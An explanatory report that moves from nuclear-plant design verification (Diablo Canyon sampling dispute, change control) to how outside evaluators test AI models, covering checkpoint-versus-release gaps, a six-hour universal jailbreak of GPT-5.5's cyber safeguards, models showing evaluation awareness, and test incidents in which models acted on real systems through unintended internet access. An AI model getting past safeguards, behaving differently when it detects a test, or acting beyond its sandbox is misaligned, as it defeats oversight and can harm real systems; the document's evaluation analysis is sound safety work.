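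Wiring errors can go unnoticed in the same way. If an electrician swaps the pressure sensor cables from two identical vessels, both sensors work and both readings look normal, but high pressure in one vessel shuts down the other. Changing the pressure in one vessel at a time reveals the swap.

A bypass deliberately stops a safety function from acting, for example while someone repairs a sensor. Testers also use bypasses so that each test doesn't shut down the plant. If staff forget to remove the bypass after a successful test, the safety function stays disabled even though the test record is accurate.

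The international standard IEC 61511, which covers safety systems of this kind in chemical plants, refineries and similar sites, requires a functional safety assessment before the hazards are present, for instance before flammable gas enters the pipes. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person who isn't part of the project design team. After installation and final testing, the team confirms, among other things, that:

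- the installed system matches its safety requirements, and staff have identified and resolved any differences;
- staff have completed the validation tests;
- operating and maintenance procedures are in place, and staff have had the training they need.

The standard also requires staff to return bypasses to normal and remove temporary overrides after validation. This assessment comes late enough to cover the installed system, whereas the verification step in the Czech modification procedure comes before installation. But a team could still do much of the assessment by reading test certificates. For the pressure sensor, they would need to ask whether the technician had applied real pressure or only a current.

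### Why a hash and a functional test are both necessary

A functional test can find the pressure sensor error, but a hash can't. The same can be true of an incomplete software change. ONR's *Hinkley Point C inspection ID 54097* (2025) describes an inspector who sampled records of software changes to the crane inside the reactor building and found a modification that engineers had only partly implemented. The inspector thought that commissioning tests would have caught it. If the incomplete version was also the official release, its hash would have matched.

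Functional tests can miss a wrong version. Suppose version 2.0 of the hoist's controller ignores a broken load sensor, while version 2.1 stops the hoist. Both prevent the hoist from lifting a load of 11 kilonewtons, so a test with that load can't distinguish them, but their hashes differ. A test with a broken sensor would reveal the difference, but the tester would have to know to look for it. Testing everything is impractical because even two 16-bit inputs have more than four billion combinations, before counting differences in order or timing. In a common position on safety-critical software published by ONR, nuclear regulators say that an assessment can't be limited to verifying and testing the finished code.

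A test also has to use the equipment that will go into service. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, engineers were testing a prototype of Sizewell B's computer-based protection system in November 1990, but none of the prototype's hardware would be used on the reactor. Such tests could reveal design errors but not a bad connection in the final cabinets. The regulator would not allow fuel loading until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system.

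Staff should do the final check of hashes and settings after the last functional test, because engineers often adjust a system during testing. If staff record the settings on Monday and an engineer raises a trip point on Tuesday to stop false alarms, Monday's record won't match the system that starts up on Wednesday.

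## Sample sizes, discrepancies and later changes

Comparing one controller's hash takes minutes, but a nuclear plant has thousands of pipe supports, cables and calculations, so reviewers usually check a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how they chose the sample and what sort of error they are looking for.

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the items are wrong and a reviewer picks $n$ of them at random. Each pick has a chance of $1-p$ of being a sound item, so the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong item is

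$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 2% of the items are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 70% chance of including at least one wrong item. The reviewer needs a sample of about 149 to raise this chance to 95%.

| Share of items that are wrong | Chance that 60 items include one | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

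Finding no errors in a sample of 60 items is good evidence that fewer than about 5% of all the items are wrong, but weak evidence against an error rate of 1%. In a plant with 3,000 pipe supports, an error rate of 1% would mean 30 bad supports.

The formula assumes that every item is equally likely to be picked and that the total is much larger than the sample. (If the total is small, the chance of finding a wrong item is slightly higher.) It also assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong item in the sample. If reviewers notice only half of them, a true rate of 2% is as hard to detect as a rate of 1%, and they need to check 299 items instead of 149.

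A fault is particularly hard to recognise when the error is systematic, meaning that many items inherit it from one source. Suppose that designers worked out the 3,000 supports from 50 drawings, 60 to a drawing, and that one drawing is wrong. Again, 2% of the supports are wrong, but an inspector who compares each support with its drawing will find that all 3,000 match. A reviewer who checks a sample of supports against the building itself could find the error, but would need to sample 149 for a 95% chance of doing so. Checking the 50 drawings against the building would find it with a third of the work.

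The best items to check first are therefore the inputs that many other items depend on, and the hand-overs of those inputs between organisations. At Diablo Canyon, comparing one sketch with one floor plan would have been more useful than inspecting hundreds of pipe supports. Random samples still help find errors that arise separately in each item, such as a bad weld.

### The dispute over Diablo Canyon's samples

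In April 1983 the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board, a panel of three judges, reopened the Diablo Canyon licensing case to hear evidence on whether PG&E had verified the design properly. The Governor of California and the Joint Intervenors, who opposed the company, claimed among other things that the Independent Design Verification Program (IDVP) had no statistically valid samples from which to draw conclusions.

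By then PG&E was re-checking the whole earthquake design, so the claim mattered most for the rest of the design. In that part, the reviewers had fully examined three systems: the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators in an emergency; the control room's ventilation; and the safety-related part of the 4,160-volt electrical supply. They then drew a conclusion about the whole design.

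The Governor's witness on probability was George Apostolakis, an engineering professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Direct Testimony of George Apostolakis* (1983), he pointed out that checking an entire design shows whether it meets the NRC's criteria, while checking part of it can only give a probability that it does. He thought that the IDVP had not dealt with the consequences of checking only part. Nobody had decided what rate of undetected errors would be acceptable, and nobody could estimate the actual rate, because the reviewers hadn't chosen the systems at random. He also knew of no nuclear plant that had been licensed based on a sample after its quality assurance programme had failed.

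Apostolakis gave a plausible example of how expert judgement could bias a sample. The reviewers had favoured complex designs because they expected more errors there. But PG&E's managers might have recognised the same difficulty and given that work to their best engineers, so the sample would under-represent the people most likely to make mistakes. He also saw a problem with the reviewers treating some of the errors they found as isolated rather than as signs of a wider fault. If the three systems sampled were typical, similar errors remained in the others, and if they weren't, the reviewers could infer almost nothing about the others from the sample. He accepted that reviewers should still use their judgement to look wherever they had reason to suspect a fault.

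Two statisticians went further in written testimony for the Joint Intervenors. In *Direct Testimony of Dr. Peter J. Kempthorne and Dr. Francisco J. Samaniego* (1983), they said that the IDVP's statements about the design as a whole had "no scientific validity". They recommended stratified random sampling, in which engineers divide the plant into groups of similar items and sample randomly from each. They also objected that the plan required reviewers to report "significant" departures from the original design but didn't define "significant". Deciding what counts as significant after seeing the results can easily bias the outcome.

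The IDVP's leaders replied in *Testimony on Behalf of the Independent Design Verification Program* (Cooper, Cloud and colleagues, 1983) that they had never intended to use statistical sampling. They said they had picked systems that involved many design groups and many hand-overs between those groups. The feedwater system had to meet criteria from the reactor's supplier, its design passed through several PG&E departments, and it often appeared in the most important accident sequences in risk studies. The ventilation system involved an outside contractor and carried air instead of water. Together, the three systems covered every PG&E group responsible for this kind of system design.

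The reviewers also widened the search when they found an error that might recur. In testimony that Zerbe (1983) forwarded to the NRC's commissioners in *Diablo Canyon License Suspension*, PG&E gives the example of cables in the ventilation system that were not spaced as the design criteria required. This led to a check of cable spacing in every system in the plant. A sample of three systems can therefore support a broader conclusion about cable spacing than about an error that nobody noticed.

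The IDVP's original plans promised an evaluation by a statistical expert. Its leaders dropped the idea after NRC staff wrote that rigorous statistical techniques were largely inappropriate for checking a design, although they later agreed to PG&E's choice of a statistician. The IDVP's leaders claimed there was "very little likelihood" that a significant error remained, but didn't claim to have found every error.

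NRC staff supported them. In testimony that Zerbe also forwarded, Jim Knight and two colleagues argued that an estimated number of errors is a very small part of what an engineer needs to know. Errors vary greatly in importance, and the three thought it more useful to learn how the designers had made their judgements. Their objection to counting errors is fair, but it doesn't address Apostolakis's point that the sample might have missed the weakest designers.

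The parties also disagreed about which contractors should have been included. PG&E had used 61 contractors on safety-related services, and Cooper and colleagues included nine in their record of who had passed design information to whom. They excluded 43 because these had not contributed significantly to the final design, and another nine, including the reactor supplier, Westinghouse, for various reasons. The Joint Intervenors (1983) argued that the review had wrongly omitted contractors. Whether or not each exclusion was justified, an excluded contractor can't be sampled, so the formula doesn't apply to its errors.

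In 1984 the Appeal Board ruled in PG&E's favour on Unit 1. It found that PG&E's verification work met the standard in the NRC's quality assurance rules, which require "adequate confidence" that safety equipment will perform satisfactorily in service. It withheld a decision on Unit 2, where the IDVP had taken no sample. According to the NRC chairman's June 1984 letter to Congressman Leon Panetta, the Board also set a condition on how PG&E could operate the component cooling water system.

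The *Answer of Pacific Gas and Electric Company to Petitions for Review* (1984), in which PG&E's lawyers opposed an appeal against the ruling, summarises the Board's findings on sampling. By the lawyers' account, the Board held that the law requires reasonable assurance, which nobody can convert into a probability of error, and found the statistical evidence of little use. The Board accepted that some design errors probably remained, but noted that even the witnesses PG&E's opponents relied on thought it extremely unlikely that any of these affected safety. California's utilities regulator, the CPUC (1988), records that the NRC fully reinstated the low-power licence in 1984.

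The statisticians were right that a sample chosen by judgement can't give an error rate. The number of calculations the IDVP checked within each system doesn't solve this, because items in one system often share designers and inputs. If one system in five had a serious fault of its own, three systems picked at random would include at least one of them only 49% of the time. But the IDVP's approach was better suited to the kind of error that started the case. A random sample of pipe supports, each compared with its own design, would have missed the mislabelled sketch. Reviewers can use both methods, tracing the shared inputs by judgement and then sampling the remaining items at random.

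The weakest part of PG&E's case was the belief that the undetected errors were minor. The Governor complained that the IDVP had given an opinion on the safety significance of undetected errors but not of the errors it found. PG&E answered that the IDVP had been asked to measure compliance with the licence criteria, and that its opinion on undetected errors was a matter of judgement. Apostolakis thought only a probabilistic risk assessment could settle how much such errors mattered.

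### What follows a finding

A reviewer who finds a discrepancy should record it before anyone decides whether it matters. A review of the San Onofre plant in California, done at about the same time as the IDVP's, followed the procedure in General Atomic's *Independent Verification of San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3* (1982). A reviewer needed no approval to file a potential finding, and the report stayed on file even if it turned out to be wrong. The head of the task and the original designer could comment on the report, but only the reviewer could decide whether to change its text. The project kept all comments, including those the reviewer rejected.

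The head of the task and the designer could still overrule the reviewer and dismiss a potential finding if both thought it invalid and a committee agreed. A valid potential finding became a "finding" if it could create a substantial safety hazard, either directly or because it suggested a repeated fault. Otherwise it became an "observation". The file contains about 170 numbered reports, and seven became findings that required a plan for correction.

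Someone then has to judge whether the plant is safe to operate in the meantime. This judgement often comes before a full analysis, and people can reasonably disagree about it. When new earthquake data implied stronger shaking at Diablo Canyon than the plant's design assumed, PG&E quickly assessed whether its equipment would still work. An NRC inspection report accepted this assessment as an initial basis for reasonable assurance. The inspector disagreed with the report, arguing that the assessment met neither PG&E's own procedure nor the NRC's standard. A quick judgement is more useful if it includes its assumptions and a deadline for the full analysis that will replace it. At Davis-Besse, the later analysis found two serious deviations that the two-day reviews had passed.

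The next step is to look for the same cause elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues describe how one of PG&E's contractors had used a computer program called CONTEMPT to calculate how hot certain rooms would get if a steam pipe broke. Equipment in those rooms has to survive the heat. The reviewers found that CONTEMPT gave lower temperatures than their own program and couldn't properly model rooms that open into each other. They then recalculated the temperatures and pressures from the plant drawings, without referring to the contractor's work, and got higher values. The contractor had also miscalculated some of the inputs.

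The contractor had used CONTEMPT for other rooms as well, so PG&E's project recalculated all of these temperatures and pressures with a different program. The reviewers tested that program against their own and checked about twelve of the new calculations before they closed the file.

How far to search depends on how broadly the reviewer describes the cause. Apostolakis noted that three of the IDVP's files involved misused computer programs, but that the reviewers hadn't treated this as a general problem because the programs and the types of error differed. A reviewer who concludes that "CONTEMPT is unsuitable for connected rooms" will search only that program's results, while one who concludes that "engineers here use programs outside their limits" will search the results of every program in use. The second search takes far more work, so a reasonable compromise is to sample a few other programs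 before deciding.

Finally, the owner corrects the plant, the analysis or both. The IDVP checked PG&E's corrections and sent an item back if it still failed the licence criteria. Corrections need checking because they are also changes and can introduce new discrepancies.

### Bounding and sensitivity analysis

An engineer can sometimes show that a discrepancy is harmless without measuring it exactly. In a bounding analysis, the engineer replaces an uncertain value with one at least as bad as the worst the system could have. If the system still passes, the engineer doesn't need the true value. For example, if nobody can measure the workshop hoist's cable precisely but it is certainly at least 11 millimetres thick, the engineer can assume it is 11 millimetres, and the hoist passes on that assumption.

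A value that looks cautious may not be the worst case. Suppose that a valve on a pipe has a mass of 100 kilograms, and that the pipe's natural frequency is 10 hertz, where the floor's response spectrum peaks at 2 g. An analyst who doesn't know the mass assumes 150 kilograms, to be safe. The extra mass lowers the calculated frequency to

$$10 \times \sqrt{\frac{100}{150}} \approx 8.2 \text{ hertz}$$

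and if the spectrum there is only 1 g, the calculated force is 150 times $g$, or about 1.5 kilonewtons. The true force is 100 times $2g$, about 2 kilonewtons. The "cautious" assumption underestimates it by a quarter. (The numbers are invented, and the valve is assumed to provide nearly all of the mass.) The analyst should try a range of masses and use the highest force.

A bound can also fail because the two analyses follow different rules. *Diablo Canyon Seismic DPO*, a dissent within the NRC that the agency later rejected, concerned whether earlier analysis already covered the shaking expected from newly studied faults or whether PG&E needed a licence amendment. Comparing the peaks of two earthquake curves isn't enough to settle such a dispute, because the earlier analysis may have allowed higher stresses in the steel or assumed that the building would absorb more of the motion. The plant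 might then fail under the stricter rules even if the new curve is lower.

In a sensitivity analysis, the engineer varies an input to see how much the conclusion changes. With a 12-millimetre cable, the hoist passes until the load reaches 16 kilonewtons. Limits like this show which measurements need the most care, but they apply only while the other inputs stay the same. With an 11-millimetre cable, the limit falls to about 13 kilonewtons.

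Varying the numbers in a model also can't reveal something the model leaves out, such as the beams missing from PG&E's original model of the annulus.

Both techniques are easy to misuse to dismiss a discrepancy. An engineer whose first calculation fails may replace its cautious assumptions with realistic ones, and this may be justified. NRC staff considered the IDVP's class B errors, which such a calculation could resolve, to have little or no safety significance in themselves. But engineers rarely revisit a calculation that passes, so they remove excess caution from the failed calculations and leave any excess optimism in those that passed. Setting the acceptance limit and the range of inputs before running the calculation makes this misuse harder, and follows the advice Kempthorne and Samaniego gave about samples.

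### Changes after the review

The installed system keeps changing after the reviewer leaves. Management of change means assessing each change before anyone makes it, deciding who must approve it, and updating the documents and analyses afterwards. Its value depends on people recognising that they are making a change. A mechanic who replaces a worn cable with a thinner one may see this as a repair rather than a change.

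In the United States, 10 CFR 50.59 determines which changes to a licensed reactor need the NRC's approval in advance. It covers changes to the plant and procedures described in the final safety analysis report, and tests or experiments that the report doesn't describe. In practice, the plant's staff begin with a screening, a short assessment of whether the proposal could adversely affect a safety-related function described in the report, how operators perform or control that function, or a method of analysis. If it couldn't, they record why, and the rule requires no further evaluation.

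If it could, they evaluate it against eight criteria. The owner must obtain a licence amendment first if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, in the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or in the consequences of either;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material;
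- depart from the method of analysis that the report used to establish the plant's safety.

An owner must also get an amendment for any change to the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence.

The criterion about methods covers a case that a hardware inspection would miss. An owner could switch to a less cautious calculation and get a larger calculated safety margin without changing any equipment.

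The screening has two weaknesses. The owner's staff compare the proposal with the safety report, so if the report does not match the actual plant, they can follow the procedure correctly and still get the wrong answer. The same staff also decide, at least at first, whether the regulator will review the change. NRC inspectors can examine these decisions later, but by then an unsuitable part may already be in service.

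Some events should reopen an assessment even if nobody has proposed a change. A reviewer can list them in advance, as in this example for the hoist.

| What happens | Example | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant property goes outside its stated limit | The cable wears below 9.5 mm | The strength calculation |
| Several small changes add up | An 11 mm cable and a load of 14 kN | The strength calculation, using all current values |
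| Someone finds an error in a shared input or tool | The cable supplier withdraws its strength figures | Every finding that used those figures |
| The system gets a new use | The workshop starts lifting people | The safety requirements, then everything based on them |
| Experience contradicts the analysis | A strand breaks at normal load | The assumptions, starting with rust and jerking loads |

Most later changes require repeating only part of the review, provided that the reviewer recorded which findings depend on which inputs. If the supplier withdraws its figures and nobody knows which calculations used them, someone has to check every calculation.

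## Which AI system an outside evaluator actually tests

People usually modify a plant after its review, but an AI model often changes during the review, because outside evaluators tend to get it in the last weeks before release, when the developer is still training it and adjusting the software around it. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the model two weeks later. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety tests, the checkpoints that SecureBio tested differed slightly from the released model.

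### What can differ between test and release

A newer checkpoint of a model can do things that an older one can't. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests whether models can attack simulated computer networks. The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an attack on a simulated company in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no model had yet completed one on a simulated industrial control system. UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and reported that it completed both simulations. The earlier finding that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the second simulation was no longer true, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

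Safeguards can differ between users as well as between versions. GPT-5.5 is trained to refuse some requests, and a fast classifier sends conversations about cybersecurity to a second model, which blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI places fewer restrictions on security professionals it has vetted. The service therefore has several installed configurations at once, so an evaluator reporting on its safeguards has to specify which users the finding covers and which layers of safeguards were switched on. OpenAI reports that expert testers could get the model itself to fail on requests about biological misuse, but that a classifier identified the relevant high-priority cases. A test of the model alone could have led to the opposite conclusion from a test of the whole service.

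The system prompt matters most where it contains the safety rules. When GPT-5.5 operates a computer, it should ask the user to confirm risky actions, and the system prompt specifies when to ask. Developers who build products on the model can change those rules, so a good test result with OpenAI's wording is weak evidence about a product whose developer has loosened them.

Evaluators also choose the tools and the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's next flagship model scored about 68% on a test of rare biological knowledge, both with and without OpenAI's Codex harness. A harness may make little difference when the model only has to write an answer, but it does more when the model must run programs and recover from its own mistakes.

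A larger computing budget can move a result across a threshold even when the model's weights stay the same. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but it follows several lines of reasoning in parallel. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, with refusals excluded, the standard version scored below the 80% expert baseline and Pro scored just under 82%. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as a good guide to Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it expects the parallel setting to matter. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt on a simulated network. Scores were still rising at that limit, so they don't establish the most the model can do.

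For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and its capability evaluations at the highest, to get an upper bound. Both choices are sensible, but the two sets of results come from different configurations, and the safety scores don't directly cover users who select the highest setting.

Even a test that uses the same model as the live service may not reproduce how the service behaves. OpenAI ran most of its GPT-5.5 evaluations outside the live service, and one of them included a check for this difference. To predict how often GPT-5.5 would produce prohibited content, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.4, removed the last answer and had GPT-5.5 write a new one. It also had GPT-5.4 write new answers. If the test setup had matched the service, GPT-5.4's new answers would have contained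 prohibited content about as often as its original ones. The rates differed, and OpenAI warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. Few evaluations include a comparison like this, though it takes little extra work once the setup exists.

### Differences that evaluators ask for

An evaluator may have good reason to test a system that no customer will ever use. Suppose that a model without safeguards would complete 60% of a set of harmful tasks, and that the safeguards stop 95% of attempts. (The numbers are invented, and the sum assumes that the safeguards stop easy and hard tasks equally often.) The public service then completes

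$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.95) = 0.03$$

or 3% of the tasks. An evaluator who has only the public service sees 3% and can't tell whether the model is incapable or well guarded. This matters because anyone who finds a way past the safeguards gets the 60%. With a reduced-refusal version, the evaluator can measure the 60% directly but learns nothing about the 95%. That version is the right one for estimating capability and the wrong one for judging safeguards.

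SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much results can depend on which version is tested. One task was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening DNA suppliers use. The launch candidate refused it outright, but a "railfree" variant, with no filters and no learned refusals, scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested. SecureBio tested the safeguards after OpenAI released the model, and the released version refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. Only some trusted organisations had access to GPT-5.6 Sol at the time, so even this result may not carry over to a wider release with different filters.

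A version with only some of its safeguards removed can make it hard to measure either the model's ability or its safeguards. The GPT-5.5 checkpoints had OpenAI's filters switched off but kept the refusals they had learned in training. SecureBio's report on those tests says the later checkpoint refused so many of the protein-design tasks that it was difficult to draw conclusions about its ability. SecureBio also could not judge how well GPT-5.5 would refuse harmful requests in service. Its refusal score was lower than GPT-5.4's, but GPT-5.4 had been tested with its filters on. Some refusals also included part of the answer, so a count of refusals overstates how much the model withheld. The same checkpoint was suitable for the written knowledge tests, where it refused almost nothing.

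Removing some safeguards can also help testers find weaknesses in the others faster. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI let the institute read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models, switched off selected protections so that testers could examine the others, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the faults were in the connections between parts of the product, where harmful content could enter or leave without passing through moderation. Testers who examined the model and the filters separately would miss these faults.

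By the end, the testers could not find an attack that worked everywhere without using sophisticated techniques and setting off many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that a real attacker would probably be noticed and eventually banned. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on the banning system, which OpenAI had switched off for the test.

Evaluators sometimes test a combination of versions. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.5's cyber abilities with the launch version and switched to a reduced-refusal version whenever the launch version refused, which no customer can do. This combination reasonably approximates what an attacker who has learned to get past refusals could use, but it would be misleading as a description of what an ordinary user gets.

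A developer may also decide that a changed model doesn't need a full set of new tests. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further on material from the life sciences. It tested the new model's biological and cyber abilities, but relied on the GPT-5.5 assessment for the risk that the model could speed up AI research, explaining that the new training data was unrelated to that risk. This argument is plausible, but so was the mistaken argument that Ariane 4's inertial unit would work on Ariane 5. Repeating one or two of the old tests on the new model would check whether OpenAI's argument holds.

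### When only the developer knows

A developer may deliberately make the tested and released versions different while the evaluator, or the people who read the results, believe they are the same. Two well-known cases from 2025 involved public rankings, where the stakes were lower than in a safety test.

LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a version of it took second place in the ranking. Meta's announcement described that entry as an experimental chat version, but many readers thought the score was for the model they could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked about 32nd. People noticed the difference quickly because Meta had published the weights,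 so anyone could run the released model and compare its style with the answers on the website. They couldn't have done that with a model available only through the developer's servers.

The second case involves ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In December 2024 the foundation reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with roughly 170 times as much computing. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the foundation tested that version and got 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. It also ran with less computing than the preview. Because both the weights and the amount of computing had changed, the scores can't show how much each contributed to the drop. The early score was accurate, since the foundation had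 labelled the model a preview, but it was a mistake to expect the same score from a later product because it was also called o3.

In both cases the tested version did better than the released one. In a safety test, whether such a gap is worrying depends on the finding. If the tested version is more capable than the release, the capability estimate will be too high, which is the more cautious error. If the tested version has stronger safeguards, the public gets less protection than the report describes.

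### The GPT-5.5 safeguard test of April 2026

The most instructive accidental difference so far arose in UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The safeguards matter because OpenAI offers the model to the general public despite rating its cyber capability as High, one level below Critical. In the institute's capability tests, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. It judged that GPT-5.5 may be able to attack at least small, poorly protected company networks on its own once an attacker has gained access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about well-defended networks.

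The institute's experts then red-teamed the safeguards, attacking them as an adversary would. In six hours, they developed a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards that works for many different requests. With it, they got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps.

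OpenAI says it then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave UK AISI had "a configuration issue", so the institute couldn't verify whether the final configuration worked. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without that confirmation. The system card gives no further details of the issue.

The card also describes separate campaigns in which other outside experts attacked the cyber safeguards. OpenAI used their results to check successive versions of its safety settings, and reports that the final launch configuration blocked all of the verified high-severity jailbreaks from these campaigns. The pieces of evidence concern different versions of the safeguards:

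| Evidence | Version of the safeguards | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's jailbreak | Before the updates | Experts could defeat the safeguards in hours, for every request on OpenAI's list | Whether the method still worked at launch |
| OpenAI's updates | At launch | OpenAI responded to the finding | How much the updates helped |
| UK AISI's attempt to verify the final configuration | A wrongly configured version | Nothing about the launch safeguards, good or bad | Everything that it was meant to establish |
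| The other campaigns | At launch | The serious attacks that those experts had found, and that someone had verified, no longer worked | New attacks, and UK AISI's jailbreak |

The last row is the only direct evidence about the safeguards that users actually faced, but it is narrow. As worded, the claim covers jailbreaks "from these campaigns", and the institute's test was a separate exercise. OpenAI may well have blocked the institute's method too, since it made its updates after learning of that method, but it doesn't claim this in the card.

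Blocking old attacks also doesn't show that the safeguards would withstand new ones, since an attacker whose method fails will alter it and try again. The sampling arithmetic for pipe supports doesn't apply here. Blocking 59 jailbreaks doesn't imply that fewer than 5% of new ones would succeed, because nobody picked the 59 at random and OpenAI had seen them while it was improving the safeguards.

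The institute's experts, by contrast, were outside the company and free to invent methods, but their finding is about safeguards that OpenAI has since changed. Fresh attacks by outsiders on the launch configuration were still missing. The experts already had a jailbreak that had taken only six hours to develop, so trying it on a corrected version would presumably have taken less time, although searching for new methods could have taken weeks.

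The system card places the fault in the version that OpenAI provided to the institute, but The Decoder, summarising the institute's own account, places it in the deployed version. This matters because a fault in the evaluator's copy spoils a test, while a fault in the deployed version could leave the public with weaker safeguards than OpenAI intended. The card is the better source on what OpenAI supplied, and The Decoder's "deployed" may just be loose wording. The Decoder also reports two successful network attacks in ten attempts where the card reports one, so the two accounts may draw on results from different dates.

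In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that monitoring and account bans add protection and that the updated safeguards might be robust. But he objected that nobody outside the company could confirm that they were, and that the company had no obligation to wait for confirmation. The criticism is fair about the final safeguards but applies less to GPT-5.5's capabilities, which several outside organisations had measured.

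One thing did go right, in that somebody recognised the fault. At Diablo Canyon, the wrong sketch produced plausible numbers for years. If the faulty version of GPT-5.5 had happened to block the jailbreak for some unrelated reason, the institute might have reported that the updates worked. An evaluator can reduce this risk by starting with a few requests whose outcome should differ between the old safeguards and the new ones. If the answers match the old safeguards, the evaluator has the wrong version and can ask for another before spending any time on it. (More thorough ways to test whether a served model is the one evaluated also exist.)

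### Whether SecureBio repeated its tests

The system card says that SecureBio planned to re-run its evaluations on the deployed GPT-5.5 and report any differences as needed. SecureBio's later results suggest that it did test the model again, at least in part.

The evidence comes from World-Class Bio, a set of 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The later of the two pre-release checkpoints scored 53.2% in April. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio says the new model scored 68%, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. This implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%, nearly six points more than the checkpoint.

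Refusals can't explain the whole gap. The checkpoint refused 4.9% of the questions, and leaving those out would raise its score to at most

$$\frac{53.2}{1 - 0.049} \approx 56\%.$$

The harness could also explain the difference, because SecureBio also used Codex in the GPT-5.6 tests, though it made no visible difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's own score on these questions. The remaining possible explanation is that the released weights were better than the checkpoint's. SecureBio doesn't say in its summary which explanation is correct, or whether the second score came from the promised re-run.

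If the released model was better, the April test underestimated it. SecureBio's main conclusion would still hold, because the weaker checkpoint had already beaten essentially all of the human experts who took the test. In the Mythos Preview case, however, a newer checkpoint reversed the finding. Improvements in a later version can overturn a finding that a model can't do something, but they don't undermine a finding that it outperforms human experts.

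SecureBio's published practices now include asking developers for pre-release snapshots as close as possible to the deployed configuration, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. The developer decides what to supply.

### Newer system cards

The same questions apply to more recent models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and says in its system card that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It bases this on offline tests and on a programme of internal and external "jailbreak testing and remediation". Both are useful evidence, but each has a gap, as the GPT-5.5 case shows. Offline tests leave out parts of the live service. Remediation means that OpenAI changed the safeguards after each round of testing to fix what the testers found, so only tests run after the last fix apply to the released version.

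The released version of Astra may also respond differently to different users, because OpenAI trained it to allow adjustments for those flagged as potentially high risk. An evaluator's results could therefore depend on whether OpenAI has flagged the evaluator's account, and results from one type of account might not apply to the other.

The installed system also keeps changing after release. OpenAI's index of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so an undated result for "GPT-6 Sol" could refer to more than one version.

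### The test environment is part of the configuration

Test results also depend on the files the model can open, the networks it can reach, and the people or programs that respond to it. Even when an evaluator tests the right checkpoint, a report that the model solved a problem without internet access is false if the internet was on.

Evaluators often simulate a system's surroundings, and they have good reason to. OpenAI wanted to know how GPT-5.5 would behave in its own staff's coding work, but real tools could have changed live systems, so it built a simulator that produced the tools' replies. To check whether the simulation was realistic, OpenAI showed GPT-5.4 the original record of a task alongside a simulated one and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It apparently could hardly tell them apart, though a more capable model might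 have spotted differences. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 expressed some awareness of being evaluated in 22.1% of samples.

In the summer of 2026, two outside evaluators found that their test environments weren't what they had assumed. In both cases, OpenAI models acted on real systems outside the test. Irregular, a security company, was running tests in which models search for hidden information on simulated systems, and UK AISI was running attacks on three connected simulated networks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed both incidents on 4 August.

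| Test | What the evaluator assumed | What was true | Which check would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | The models had no internet access | A configuration error had left the test environment online | Try to reach an outside address from inside the environment |
| Irregular | The target was fictional | Its name was also that of a real internet domain | Look up the name first, or use an ending such as ".test", which no public website can have |
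| UK AISI | The models would act only inside the simulated networks | They had live internet access, and their instructions didn't explain how they could use it | List everything the models can reach and compare it with the instructions |

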